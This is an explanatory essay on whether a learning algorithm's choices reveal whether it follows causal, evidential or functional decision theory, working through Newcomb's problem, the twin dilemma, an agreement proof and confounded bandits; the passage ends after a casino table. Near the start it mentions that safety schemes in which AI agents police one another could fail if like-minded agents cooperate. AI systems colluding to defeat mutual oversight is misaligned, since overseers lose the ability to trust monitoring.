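# Can behavior show which decision theory a learning algorithm follows?

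## The three theories and what it means for a learner to follow one

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. In most versions, the agent should, for each available action, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then take the action with the highest total, called its expected utility. The versions disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action would bring about, while evidential decision theory (EDT) counts everything the action is a sign of. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a newer rival to both, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and considers what would follow if that function had a different output wherever anyone computes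 it.

Philosophers have argued for half a century over which decision theory a rational person should follow. There is also the factual question of which theory, if any, a program that learns from experience follows in its choices. The theories give different advice mainly when an agent deals with a copy of itself or with someone who can predict it well. People are seldom in these situations, but programs might often be. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that others can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code. They also worry about safety proposals that have several agents police one another and rely on none of them cooperating, since under some decision theories like-minded agents would cooperate anyway.

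### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. The agent knows all this, cares only about the money, and cannot now change what is in the opaque box.

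In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two players who reason alike sit in separate rooms with no contact. Each either cooperates or defects. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| Agent defects | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Let q be the probability that the two make the same choice. It is 1 if one is an exact copy of the other and neither randomizes, and lower if they are less similar.

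*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the two problems are the same and differ only in their details. In each, the agent can take a small gain for certain, while a larger gain depends on something that it cannot affect but that tends to match its choice. With the payoffs above, defecting gains the agent 1 whatever the twin does, and the twin's cooperation gains the agent 2 whatever the agent does. The corresponding gains in Newcomb's problem are $1,000 and $1,000,000. Lewis counts the twin as a kind of predictor, because the obvious way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch what it does.

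### Conditioning and intervening

Write U for utility, a for an action and o for whatever the agent has observed. E stands for expected value. Each theory recommends the option that makes its own expression largest:

- EDT: E[U | a, o]
- CDT: E[U | do(a), o]
- FDT: E[U | do(decision rule)]

An EDT agent conditions on an action, meaning that it treats the action as evidence about its situation. It averages utility over the situations that fit what it has observed and in which it takes that action. If most of those situations contain a full box, that counts in the action's favor, no matter why the million is there. The average is undefined for an action with probability zero, so Yudkowsky and Soares leave such actions out of the comparison. An EDT agent that is already certain what it will do therefore has no alternatives to compare.

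Intervening works on a causal model, a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do operator sets the action to a from outside, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes only the variables downstream. All other variables keep their probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference between conditioning and intervening with an agent who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Conditional on her picking up the $1, she probably had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if something had made her take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer.

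FDT also intervenes, but on the rule that produces the action. MacDermott and colleagues explain this with twins who run the same source code. Changing the compiled program inside one machine affects only that twin's action, so an FDT agent instead imagines changing how the code compiles everywhere, which affects what both twins do. They call this dependence logical rather than physical. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that work out the same sum. If one displayed a different answer, so would the other, provided both work. An FDT agent ignores mere correlations, such as both calculators happening to be pink. The FDT expression also has no o in it, which makes the theory updateless, meaning that it picks the policy that is best before any observation and keeps to it. In these two problems, the agent observes nothing that would make this matter.

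Pearl's work explains how to learn what causes what from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable account for logical dependence, which FDT relies on. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and it matters to anyone who wants to test for FDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, presses the point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Supposing that a function has an output it does not have means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and by the usual standards of mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. For an exact copy, the intended dependence is clear enough to write into the test's description. For looser resemblances, the tester has to stipulate how far the other party's choice depends on the agent's rule, and FDT's recommendation is no better supported than that stipulation.

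### What each theory recommends

In Newcomb's problem the EDT sums, in dollars, are:

- one box: p × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − p × 1,000,000

Under EDT, taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × p exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when the predictor's accuracy p is above 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks Nozick misjudged people. At that accuracy, EDT already favors one box by a wide margin, with an expected payoff of $600,000 against $401,000 for taking both.

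The o in the formula can reverse EDT's recommendation. Neal requires that p still be the agent's own estimate after it has taken account of everything it knows, and he discusses a contestant who doesn't meet this condition. She is a graduate student in philosophy, which is all the predictor asked her about, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Given that knowledge, EDT also recommends taking both boxes, however well the predictor has done with other people.

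For CDT, let f be the probability that the opaque box is full. Intervening on the action does not change f, so one box is worth f × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth f × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of f, and the calculation does not use p.

FDT's answer depends on why the predictor is accurate. If the predictor models the agent's decision rule, intervening on the rule also changes the prediction, and FDT's expected payoffs are the same as EDT's. At p = 0.99, they are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. But Neal also describes predictors that sort people into categories, such as college-educated people with high blood pressure, and guess from what others in the category have done. Changing the output of the agent's decision rule would not change the agent's category. Unless the others in the category run the same rule, the prediction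 therefore stays the same under the intervention, and FDT should recommend both boxes by its own formula. EDT still recommends one box at the same p, as long as the agent does not know whether people in its category mostly take one box or both.

For the twin dilemma the EDT sums are:

- cooperate: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1
- defect: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 2q

Cooperating has the higher expected value when 4q > 3, or q > 0.75. For CDT, let c be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2c − 1 and defecting is worth 2c, so CDT always recommends defecting, even against an exact copy. An FDT agent facing an exact copy gets 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it cooperates. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives a simple treatment of imperfect copies. If the two decisions are 80% correlated, an agent that sets its rule to "cooperate"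 is certain to cooperate, and its opponent is 80% likely to. Treating defection the same way gives FDT a threshold of 0.75 here too. The FDT agent in that paper stops cooperating against an opponent that does not share its decision function.

By Lewis's formula for both thresholds, EDT and CDT disagree when the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small gain to the large one. Newcomb's problem has r = 0.001, which gives 0.5005, and the twin dilemma has r = 0.5, which gives 0.75. The threshold depends on the payoffs, so a tester can move it. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a version with prison terms: five years each if both confess, one year each if both stay silent, and otherwise eight years for the silent one and none for the other. There EDT recommends silence at a likeness of 80%, and the same calculation puts the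 threshold at two thirds. Being able to move the threshold is useful in practice because hardly any learner could tell an accuracy of 0.5000 from one of 0.5010, but the difference between a likeness of 0.6 and one of 0.9 is easy to learn from experience.

### Learners, policies and environments

The agent in Newcomb's problem does not have to learn anything, because it knows the rules and the predictor's accuracy from the start. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a paper about learning agents, keeps that stipulation when it restates the problem. A learning algorithm, by contrast, turns experience (what the learner observed, what it did, and what reward it got) into a policy, and revises the policy as more experience comes in. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation or history, for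 instance "take one box with probability 0.7".

The environment is whatever turns the learner's actions into new observations and rewards. An environment class is a set of environments that share a structural property. For example, one class contains all environments whose rewards depend only on the action taken and on chance. A Newcomb problem whose predictor reads the learner's policy is outside this class, because the reward also depends on how likely the learner was to choose each action.

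Suppose a learner plays this version a thousand times, and the predictor reads its current policy before each round. The learner starts out taking one box half the time, adjusts after every payment, and eventually settles on a policy. That policy is evidence about the algorithm but is distinct from it, because the same algorithm would settle on a different policy in another environment. Repetition also changes the problem, because someone who expects more rounds has an ordinary causal reason to take one box now and look like a one-boxer next time. Neal's conditions rule this out by excluding any wish to influence later predictions, and probably also by requiring that nobody play twice. A learner that needs many rounds to learn anything can't play only once, so a test has to make it indifferent to later rounds in some other way.

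### Fitting a theory and implementing it

Say that the learner ends up taking one box and cooperating with its twin. Does it follow EDT? That could mean any of three things:

1. Its choices match EDT's recommendations in the environments someone has tested.
2. Its choices would match them in every environment of some class.
3. It computes what EDT prescribes: it forms estimates of E[U | a, o], and these estimates produce its choices.

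The claims get stronger down the list. Underdetermination, where the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses, can arise for any of them.

Even on the tests, a choice matches a theory only given some beliefs and goals, so the tester has to attribute these to the learner before scoring its choices. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem and cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma fit both FDT and EDT. They would also fit CDT if the learner wrongly believed that its choice fills the box or influences the twin.

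A learner that agrees with EDT in the tested environments may not follow it across a whole class, because other rules can choose the same actions in those tests. For a different argument, Yudkowsky and Soares invent an "alphabetical decision theory" that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. "Cooperate" comes before "defect" and "one-box" before "two-box", so this rule agrees with EDT in both tests. Relabeling the actions would reveal the difference, but less silly rules might still agree with EDT after the relabeling. The choice of class also matters. If the three theories agree in every environment in the class, a learner can follow all three at once, and calling it an EDT learner would be uninformative.

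A learner can fit a theory everywhere without computing it. W. V. Quine's *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* draws this distinction for language, between rules that fit behavior and rules that guide it. Two systems of grammar may admit exactly the same English sentences, so that both fit whatever a fluent speaker says. If the speaker learned one of them at school and applies it, only that one guides him. Quine required that the speaker know the rule and be able to state it. That is too much to ask of a program, so here a theory guides a program if the calculation the theory describes causes the program's choices. For example, a program could look up its actions in a table that lists the action EDT recommends for every environment in a class. It would fit EDT perfectly on that class without ever estimating an expected utility.

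Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds this causal element into the definitions. One variable stands for the agent's subjective model of the world and another for its decision theory, and an EDT agent is one whose model determines its act through the EDT formula. If such an agent's model changes so that the formula favors a different act, the agent's act changes too. A tester can therefore move q from 0.6 to 0.9, check that the learner's estimate has moved with it, and see whether the learner switches from defecting to cooperating near 0.75. A switch near that value is better evidence of an EDT calculation than any single act of cooperation, but it isn't proof, because a big enough lookup table would switch there too.

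This last gap doesn't matter for predicting what a learner will do inside the class, because a fit throughout the class is enough for that. The mechanism does matter for predicting what the learner will do after retraining or in an unfamiliar kind of environment, where the table has no entry but the calculation may still give an answer.

Because of these difficulties, an investigator first has to know where the theories agree, since no test there can distinguish them, and then pick environments where they disagree. A choice in one of those environments still has rival explanations. The learner may hold odd beliefs, value something other than the stated payoff, suspect that it is the predictor's simulation, or have forgotten something relevant. For simple algorithms, the investigator can derive the behavior mathematically before running anything, and the results differ between learners that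 assign values to single actions and learners that score whole policies. Language models mostly do not allow such derivations, so the investigator has to rely on tests. The last step is to ask which of the three claims the results support.

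## Where the theories agree, and why tests there show nothing

Researchers usually train and test reinforcement learning programs, which learn from rewards, in games and simulations where CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same actions. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call these settings dualistic, meaning that nothing in the environment depends on anything about the agent except its actions. They consider this accurate for a program that plays chess, go or a video game. Under a few assumptions of this kind, one can prove that the theories agree. Dropping any of these assumptions can make the theories disagree, so a tester can also use the proof to find environments worth testing in.

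### What the proof assumes

At each step the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, that is, an observation and a reward. The history h is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. After a fixed number of steps the interaction ends, and the agent's utility is the sum of its rewards. Assume that:

1. The probability of the next percept depends only on the history and the action. Call it μ(e | h, a).
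2. The agent sees the whole history and remembers it.
3. Nothing hidden influences both the action and what happens next.
4. Nothing else computes or predicts the agent's policy.

The environment may still have hidden parts, such as an opponent's cards. This is not a problem as long as they affect the agent's choice only through what the agent has seen. The agent can average over the possible hands, weighting each by how likely it is given the history, and μ is that average.

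### Conditioning equals intervening

Suppose the agent is unsure which policy π it follows. After history h, it gives each candidate policy a probability P(π | h). An EDT agent conditions on the action and a CDT agent intervenes on it, so they predict the next percept like this, with both sums running over policies:

- EDT: P(e | h, a) = Σ P(π | h, a) × μ(e | h, a)
- CDT: P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(π | h) × μ(e | h, a)

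The weights in the two lines differ because an EDT agent learns something about its own policy from the action it takes, while an intervention overrides the policy and so gives no evidence about it. But μ is the same for every policy, so it factors out of each sum. The remaining weights add up to 1, so both lines reduce to μ(e | h, a).

Pearl (2013) proves the general fact behind this in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*. If someone knows the value of a variable and of everything that directly influences it, their predictions are the same whether the value came about naturally or somebody set it. They can differ when some of those influences are unknown, as in his barometer example. A low reading is evidence of a storm, but forcing the needle down is not, because air pressure influences both the needle and the weather, and a person who sees only the needle doesn't know the pressure. *Identification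 of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) restates the condition as the absence of "back-door paths", connections that start with an arrow into the action and end at the outcome. Under the four assumptions, any such path to the next percept passes through the history, which the agent knows, or through the policy, which affects the next percept only by way of the action.

This covers only one percept, but the agent cares about all its future rewards, which also depend on its later actions. EDT and CDT could therefore recommend different actions even in a very simple environment. If an EDT agent treats being lazy today as evidence that it will be lazy tomorrow, it has a reason to work today that a CDT agent lacks. Everitt and colleagues adopt the usual remedy, in which the agent works out its later choices first and then plans backward from them.

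At the last step there are no later actions, so EDT and CDT assign each action the same value and choose the same one, ties apart. One step earlier, the agent knows what it would do after each percept. The value of an action is then

Q(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) × (reward in e + best value after e)

where the sum runs over percepts. Every term is the same for both theories. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that EDT and CDT agree at every history.

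### The best plan is also best at each step

An FDT agent compares whole policies before it has observed anything. The probability of a complete history under policy π is the product, over all steps, of π(a | h) × μ(e | h, a). Since nothing else computes the policy, changing its output changes only the π factors. FDT therefore ranks policies by their ordinary expected utility. The remaining question is whether the agent would still choose to follow the top-ranked policy after it has made observations.

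Take any history h that π reaches with positive probability. The expected utility of π splits into two parts:

U(π) = (part from histories that avoid h) + P(h | π) × V(π, h)

Here V(π, h) is the expected total utility given that h has happened. What the policy does at h and afterwards cannot affect the part of U(π) that comes from histories that avoid h. An agent that remembers everything can tell h apart from every other history, so it can change its behavior from h onward without changing it elsewhere. This does not change the probability of reaching h, which depends only on earlier choices and on μ. If another continuation had a higher value at h, switching to it would therefore raise U(π). So an ex ante optimal policy, one with the highest expected utility before any observation, is also optimal at every history it reaches.

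Conversely, the policy that EDT and CDT produce by planning backward is ex ante optimal, because it has the highest possible value at the first step. At a history h that π never reaches, P(h | π) is zero and the ex ante calculation does not constrain the action, so FDT may leave open a choice that EDT and CDT determine. An agent following π never encounters such a history, so no test of its actual behavior would reveal the difference.

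### A cleaning robot

A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In a two-step example, a robot chooses at each step whether to clean or sit in its charging dock. Docking always gives a reward of 0, and cleaning at the first step gives 2. The battery is full at the second step with probability 0.9 if the robot docked first and 0.4 if it cleaned first; otherwise it is low. Cleaning at the second step gives 10 with a full battery and −5 with a low one, because the robot gets stranded.

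At the second step, the robot should clean if the battery is full and dock if it is low. Docking first is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and cleaning first is worth 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6. For FDT, one computes the value of all eight policies in advance:

| Plan for the second step | Dock first | Clean first |
|---|---|---|
| Clean if full, dock if low | 9 | 6 |
| Clean either way | 8.5 | 3 |
| Dock either way | 0 | 2 |
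| Dock if full, clean if low | −0.5 | −1 |

The best policy has a value of 9, and it prescribes the same actions as planning backward.

To see that EDT and CDT really do compute the same number, suppose the robot doesn't know its own tendencies. It thinks it is equally likely to be cautious, in which case it docks first 90% of the time, or eager, in which case it docks first 20% of the time. If it docks, the probability that it is cautious rises from 1/2 to 9/11. The chance of a full battery after docking is then

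- EDT: 9/11 × 0.9 + 2/11 × 0.9 = 0.9
- CDT: 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.9

The EDT robot has learned something about itself, but nothing that bears on the battery.

### What breaks when an assumption fails

Now suppose the electricity supplier reads the robot's program and cuts the current to eager robots, so that docking fills their batteries with probability 0.2 instead of 0.9. Under EDT, the chance of a full battery after docking is about 0.77, so docking first is worth 7.7. Under CDT, the chance is 0.55, so docking first is worth 5.5. Cleaning first is still worth 6, so EDT recommends docking and CDT recommends cleaning. FDT also recommends docking, provided the supplier counts a robot that always docks as cautious. A standard assumption of reinforcement learning, listed in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, is that the environment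 does not depend on the agent's policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues define decision processes without this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*.

The ex ante argument also fails if the policy affects what the agent observes, because P(h | π) can then depend on what π does at h. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first after seeing the million. EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes, and FDT recommends taking only the second.

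When there is a hidden common cause, μ has to be averaged over the hidden state. EDT and CDT assign that state different probabilities because only EDT treats the action as evidence about it.

If the environment contains a copy of the agent, the policy appears more than once in the probability of a history. Changing the policy then also changes what the copy does, and CDT does not account for this when evaluating an action. The twin prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example.

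When an agent forgets, one entry in its policy covers several histories, so it can no longer improve its behavior at one of them without changing it at the others. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a soccer player who picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. She succeeds only if both choices match, so the value of each choice depends on the other.

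But forgetting does not always separate EDT from CDT. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies policies that leave the agent no reason to change its behavior at any single decision point. The EDT and CDT versions of this condition coincide unless the agent can face the same decision twice without knowing it, as in the absent-minded driver problem. Even with milder forgetting, a strategy that is best at each decision point can be worse than the best plan made in advance. In one game from *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), a strategy that is best at every decision point, given suitable beliefs, is worth 2, while the best advance plan is worth nearly 2.5. The same paper describes a class of games with limited forgetting in which the two kinds of strategy always match, so the proof does not need to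 assume perfect memory.

The theories can also agree when an assumption fails. If the supplier's cut left eager robots with a 0.5 chance of a full battery, EDT would value docking first at 8.3 and CDT at 7, and both would still recommend it. To tell the theories apart, a tester has to choose payoffs that put the alternative's value between the two estimates.

### Christiano's argument and his concession

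The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an informal version of the agreement result in December 2015, in a comment on the forum post *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015). The post linked to a paper on updateless decision theory (UDT), an older relative of FDT that also selects a policy in advance. Christiano objected that the theories coincide in the paper's setting. He argued that conditioning is the same as intervening there, because the policy affects only the agent's actions, which then affect the environment causally. He added that UDT makes the same choices as EDT, because what the agent would do after observing X matters only after it has observed X. These two arguments correspond to the two halves of the proof above. He suggested forgetting as one way to make the theories differ.

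IAFF-User-111 replied that the policy might affect more than the actions. The paper's model, P(ζ | π), gives the probability of a trajectory ζ (a complete sequence of events) for each policy π. That definition allows non-causal correlations between the policy and the trajectory. Christiano had assumed a causal model that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. He agreed that a model expressing a more general kind of uncertainty could capture the difference between CDT and EDT or UDT.

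The agreement result still holds despite the concession, since it assumes exactly the kind of model Christiano had in mind. But the concession shows that the format of the learner's model matters. In the electricity supplier example, a model from policies to trajectories can assign cautious and eager robots different chances of a full battery after docking, while a model that takes only the state and the action has to assign both the same chance. A learner with the second kind of model can't represent the relevant correlation, so testing it in a Newcomb problem may measure this limitation more than its decision theory.

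Christiano added a complication that arises when an agent is uncertain what its own program will output. If one trained model predicts the average output and another predicts the probability of each possible output, the average calculated from the second model's probabilities will not generally match the first model's prediction. The proof relies on this kind of consistency when it sums over trajectories.

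### One sequential CDT and two sequential EDTs

Philosophers usually compare the theories on a single choice. Everitt and colleagues extended CDT and EDT to agents that act repeatedly, and found that EDT can be extended in two ways. In their model, a hidden state may influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent has beliefs about its own future actions and gives none of them probability zero. It values a plan by adding up the utility of each percept times its probability, and the theories differ in how they predict the next percept:

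- Sequential CDT intervenes on the next action.
- Action-evidential decision theory conditions on the next action.
- Policy-evidential decision theory conditions on the next action and on the rest of the planned policy.

A policy version of CDT would intervene on all the planned actions at once. Everitt and colleagues prove that this gives the same prediction of the next percept as intervening on the next action alone, because an intervention affects only what comes later and is no evidence about what came before. Under EDT, by contrast, a planned action can be evidence about the hidden state long before the agent takes it.

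Their example involves a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. It can see a doctor, who will test for the parasite and remove it, but this lowers the agent's utility by 4. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%. Petting it adds 1 to the agent's utility, and an untreated infection subtracts 10.

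| | Value of staying away | Sees the doctor, for −4? | Would pet the kitten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential CDT | −4.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Action-evidential | −4.3 | Yes | No |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | No | No |

Under CDT, the agent would pet the kitten, because petting doesn't cause the parasite. Under both versions of EDT, it would refuse, because petting is evidence of poor health, and this outweighs the pleasure. An action-evidential agent counts refusing as evidence of good health only once there is a kitten to refuse, whereas a policy-evidential agent already knows that it would refuse, treats this as evidence that it is healthy, and saves the doctor's fee.

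The policy-evidential result depends on a small detail of the model. Everitt and colleagues define conditioning on a policy as conditioning on the event that the agent's actual actions match it. In their model, the agent also takes a second action when no kitten appears. This action has no consequences, but it matches the plan only half the time. That halves the weight of the cases where the agent is infected and meets no kitten. Without the idle action, staying away is worth −210/41, about −5.1, under the same method, and the agent sees the doctor. One could also condition on the disposition to refuse kittens, which 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones have. The probability of infection then falls to 0.2, staying away is worth −2, and the agent skips the doctor after all.

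The definition matters even when there is no hidden state to learn about. Everitt and colleagues note that action-evidential theory and sequential CDT are then equivalent, but that policy-evidential theory may still disagree with them. Suppose two percepts are equally likely, and the agent thinks it would carry out its plan with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. Given that its actions match the plan, the first percept has a probability of 0.9, so the agent would be treating its own reliability as evidence about the percept. The agreement proof avoids this by treating the policy as a variable that the agent chooses independently of the environment, so that its value carries no information about the next percept beyond what the action already carries. Policy-evidential theory then agrees with the other two.

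### What a benchmark score is evidence of

Suppose a tester thinks CDT and EDT are equally likely to describe the cleaning robot, and then watches it dock first a thousand times. This behavior is equally probable under both theories, so by Bayes' rule the odds remain even, and more observations of it would not change them. The behavior is evidence against some other hypotheses. A robot that cared only about its next reward would clean first for the immediate 2, and one that acted at random would dock first only half the time. A high score on an ordinary benchmark similarly suggests that the learner plans ahead and has learned how its environment works, which a competent learner would do under any of the theories.

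MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by whether they are evidential, causal or functional and by whether they are updateless, which gives six combinations, including an updateless CDT and an updateless EDT. Under the four assumptions, all six recommend the same actions except when actions tie. In a tie, each theory permits any of the tied actions, so the learner's preference among them is not evidence for any one theory. The learner's mistakes may reveal something about its learning algorithm, but an expected utility formula alone does not predict which mistakes a learner will make.

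In an environment that responds only to an agent's actions, varying the rewards can reveal what the agent expects to follow from each action, but not whether it got those expectations by conditioning or by intervening. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has to choose under every possible reward scheme in such an environment. If its choices satisfy some consistency axioms, a single set of probabilities for future percepts, given the past and the agent's actions, is enough to explain them all. Even this exhaustive test could not show how the agent got those probabilities, because conditioning and intervening give the same numbers in this class of environments.

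Whether a benchmark belongs to the class depends on its details and on the learner. A chess program plays against a copy of itself when it trains by self-play, but not when it later plays a different opponent. A learner that sees only the latest frame of a video game has forgotten the earlier ones, which may matter unless the latest frame contains everything relevant to what happens next. Some researchers have deliberately built environments outside the class. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) provides benchmarks for agents that forget. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, use environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. They built these environments to measure self-reflection, but a test of decision theory can use the same method, since Newcomb's problem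 requires a predictor that simulates the learner.

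## Choosing environments in which the theories disagree

A test can tell EDT from CDT only if something the agent cares about tends to go along with its action without being an effect of it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a form that makes this easy to see. They split the facts of a situation into those the agent influences by acting and all the rest, which they call K. Both theories average utility over the possible values of K, but with different weights:

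- EDT: P(K | a)
- CDT: P(K)

FDT uses the same formula as CDT but with a smaller K, which excludes whatever depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. The contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem belong to K for CDT but not for FDT.

So for each fact that affects the payoff, a tester should ask whether it correlates with the action, whether it depends on the agent's decision procedure, and whether the agent sees it before acting. The answers sort the standard problems like this:

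| What the environment contains | Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor of the choice | Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| A copy of the agent | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| A hidden common cause | Smoking lesion | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke |
| A prediction the agent sees first | Transparent Newcomb | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
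| A message that depends on a prediction and a hidden fact | XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

Three theories can't each recommend a different action in a problem with only two options, so distinguishing all three takes at least two such problems. For example, Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail would be enough together.

Some predictors are no use for testing. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone it expects to follow EDT. Nothing the agent does in that situation affects whether it gets the money, so its behavior there doesn't show which theory it follows. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Even a fair problem can be a poor test. In "Death in Damascus", CDT has no stable recommendation because Death waits in whichever city the agent decides to go to.

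### Seeing the prediction first

In transparent Newcomb, the second box holds the million only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the $1,000 when it sees the million. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent sees the million.

The agent now knows what is in the box, so its action is no longer evidence about the contents. EDT and CDT both value taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,001,000, and both recommend taking both. FDT compares policies from before the agent looked. An agent with an empty second box will take the $1,000 in any case, so the values are:

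- leave the $1,000 on seeing the million: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010
- take both on seeing the million: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, even though the million is in plain view.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box before the agent chooses, unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent pays, because it knows that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, and an FDT agent would leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million, so neither has a reason to pay. Paying therefore distinguishes EDT from the other two theories, but only if the learner can work out what it will do later.

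A tester can also present the same problem as a different story. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he'll give her $1,000 once they arrive. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying her in the city is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb, but note that many people would pay the driver and still take both boxes. A learner that follows one of the three theories should treat the two stories alike, as long as it cares only about the stated payoffs.

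### The smoking lesion

Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem has no predictor. It imagines a world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000, and can't tell whether it has the lesion.

If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the EDT and CDT calculations are the same as in Newcomb's problem at p = 0.99. EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so it recommends refraining. CDT values smoking at $1,000 more than refraining. Only FDT treats the two problems differently, because a predictor models the agent's decision and a lesion does not. In Yudkowsky and Soares's derivation, people who like smoking run a different decision procedure from people who don't, and the agent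 can't tell which one it is running. Changing the output of the smokers' procedure doesn't change who has the lesion. That procedure controls the agent's body only if the agent has the lesion, so smoking is better by $1,000 times the probability that the agent has it.

Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. The philosopher Ellery Eells objects that the agent has to choose without knowing its own desires. Another objection is that EDT agents would all refrain from smoking, so smoking and the lesion wouldn't correlate among them. The problem therefore requires an EDT agent that lives among people who decide in some other way and doesn't know it. The tickle defense, a standard defense of EDT, holds that an agent that notices its urge to smoke already has evidence that it has the lesion and learns nothing more by smoking. A learner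 that smokes in this problem could be following any of the three theories, depending on what it knows about itself.

### A hidden common cause in a casino

A machine learning problem has a similar structure but doesn't require the agent to be mysteriously ignorant of its own desires. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and has to find out which pays best. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) adds hidden confounders, which are factors that influence both which machine the learner picks and how much that machine pays.

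In their casino, each gambler is drunk with probability 0.5, and the machines' lights blink with probability 0.5. If exactly one of these is true, the gambler naturally goes to machine 2. Otherwise he goes to machine 1. The machines can sense both factors and adjust their chance of paying out. In one of the two versions that Bareinboim and colleagues simulate, the chances are as follows, with the gambler's natural choice in bold:

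| | Sober, steady lights | Sober, blinking | Drunk, steady lights | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.40** |
| Machine 2 | 0.60 | **0.10** | **0.20** | 0.60 |

Someone who watches gamblers play as they like sees only the bold cells. Someone who sends gamblers to machines by tossing a coin sees each whole row:

| | Gamblers choose | A coin chooses |
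|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Machine 2 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

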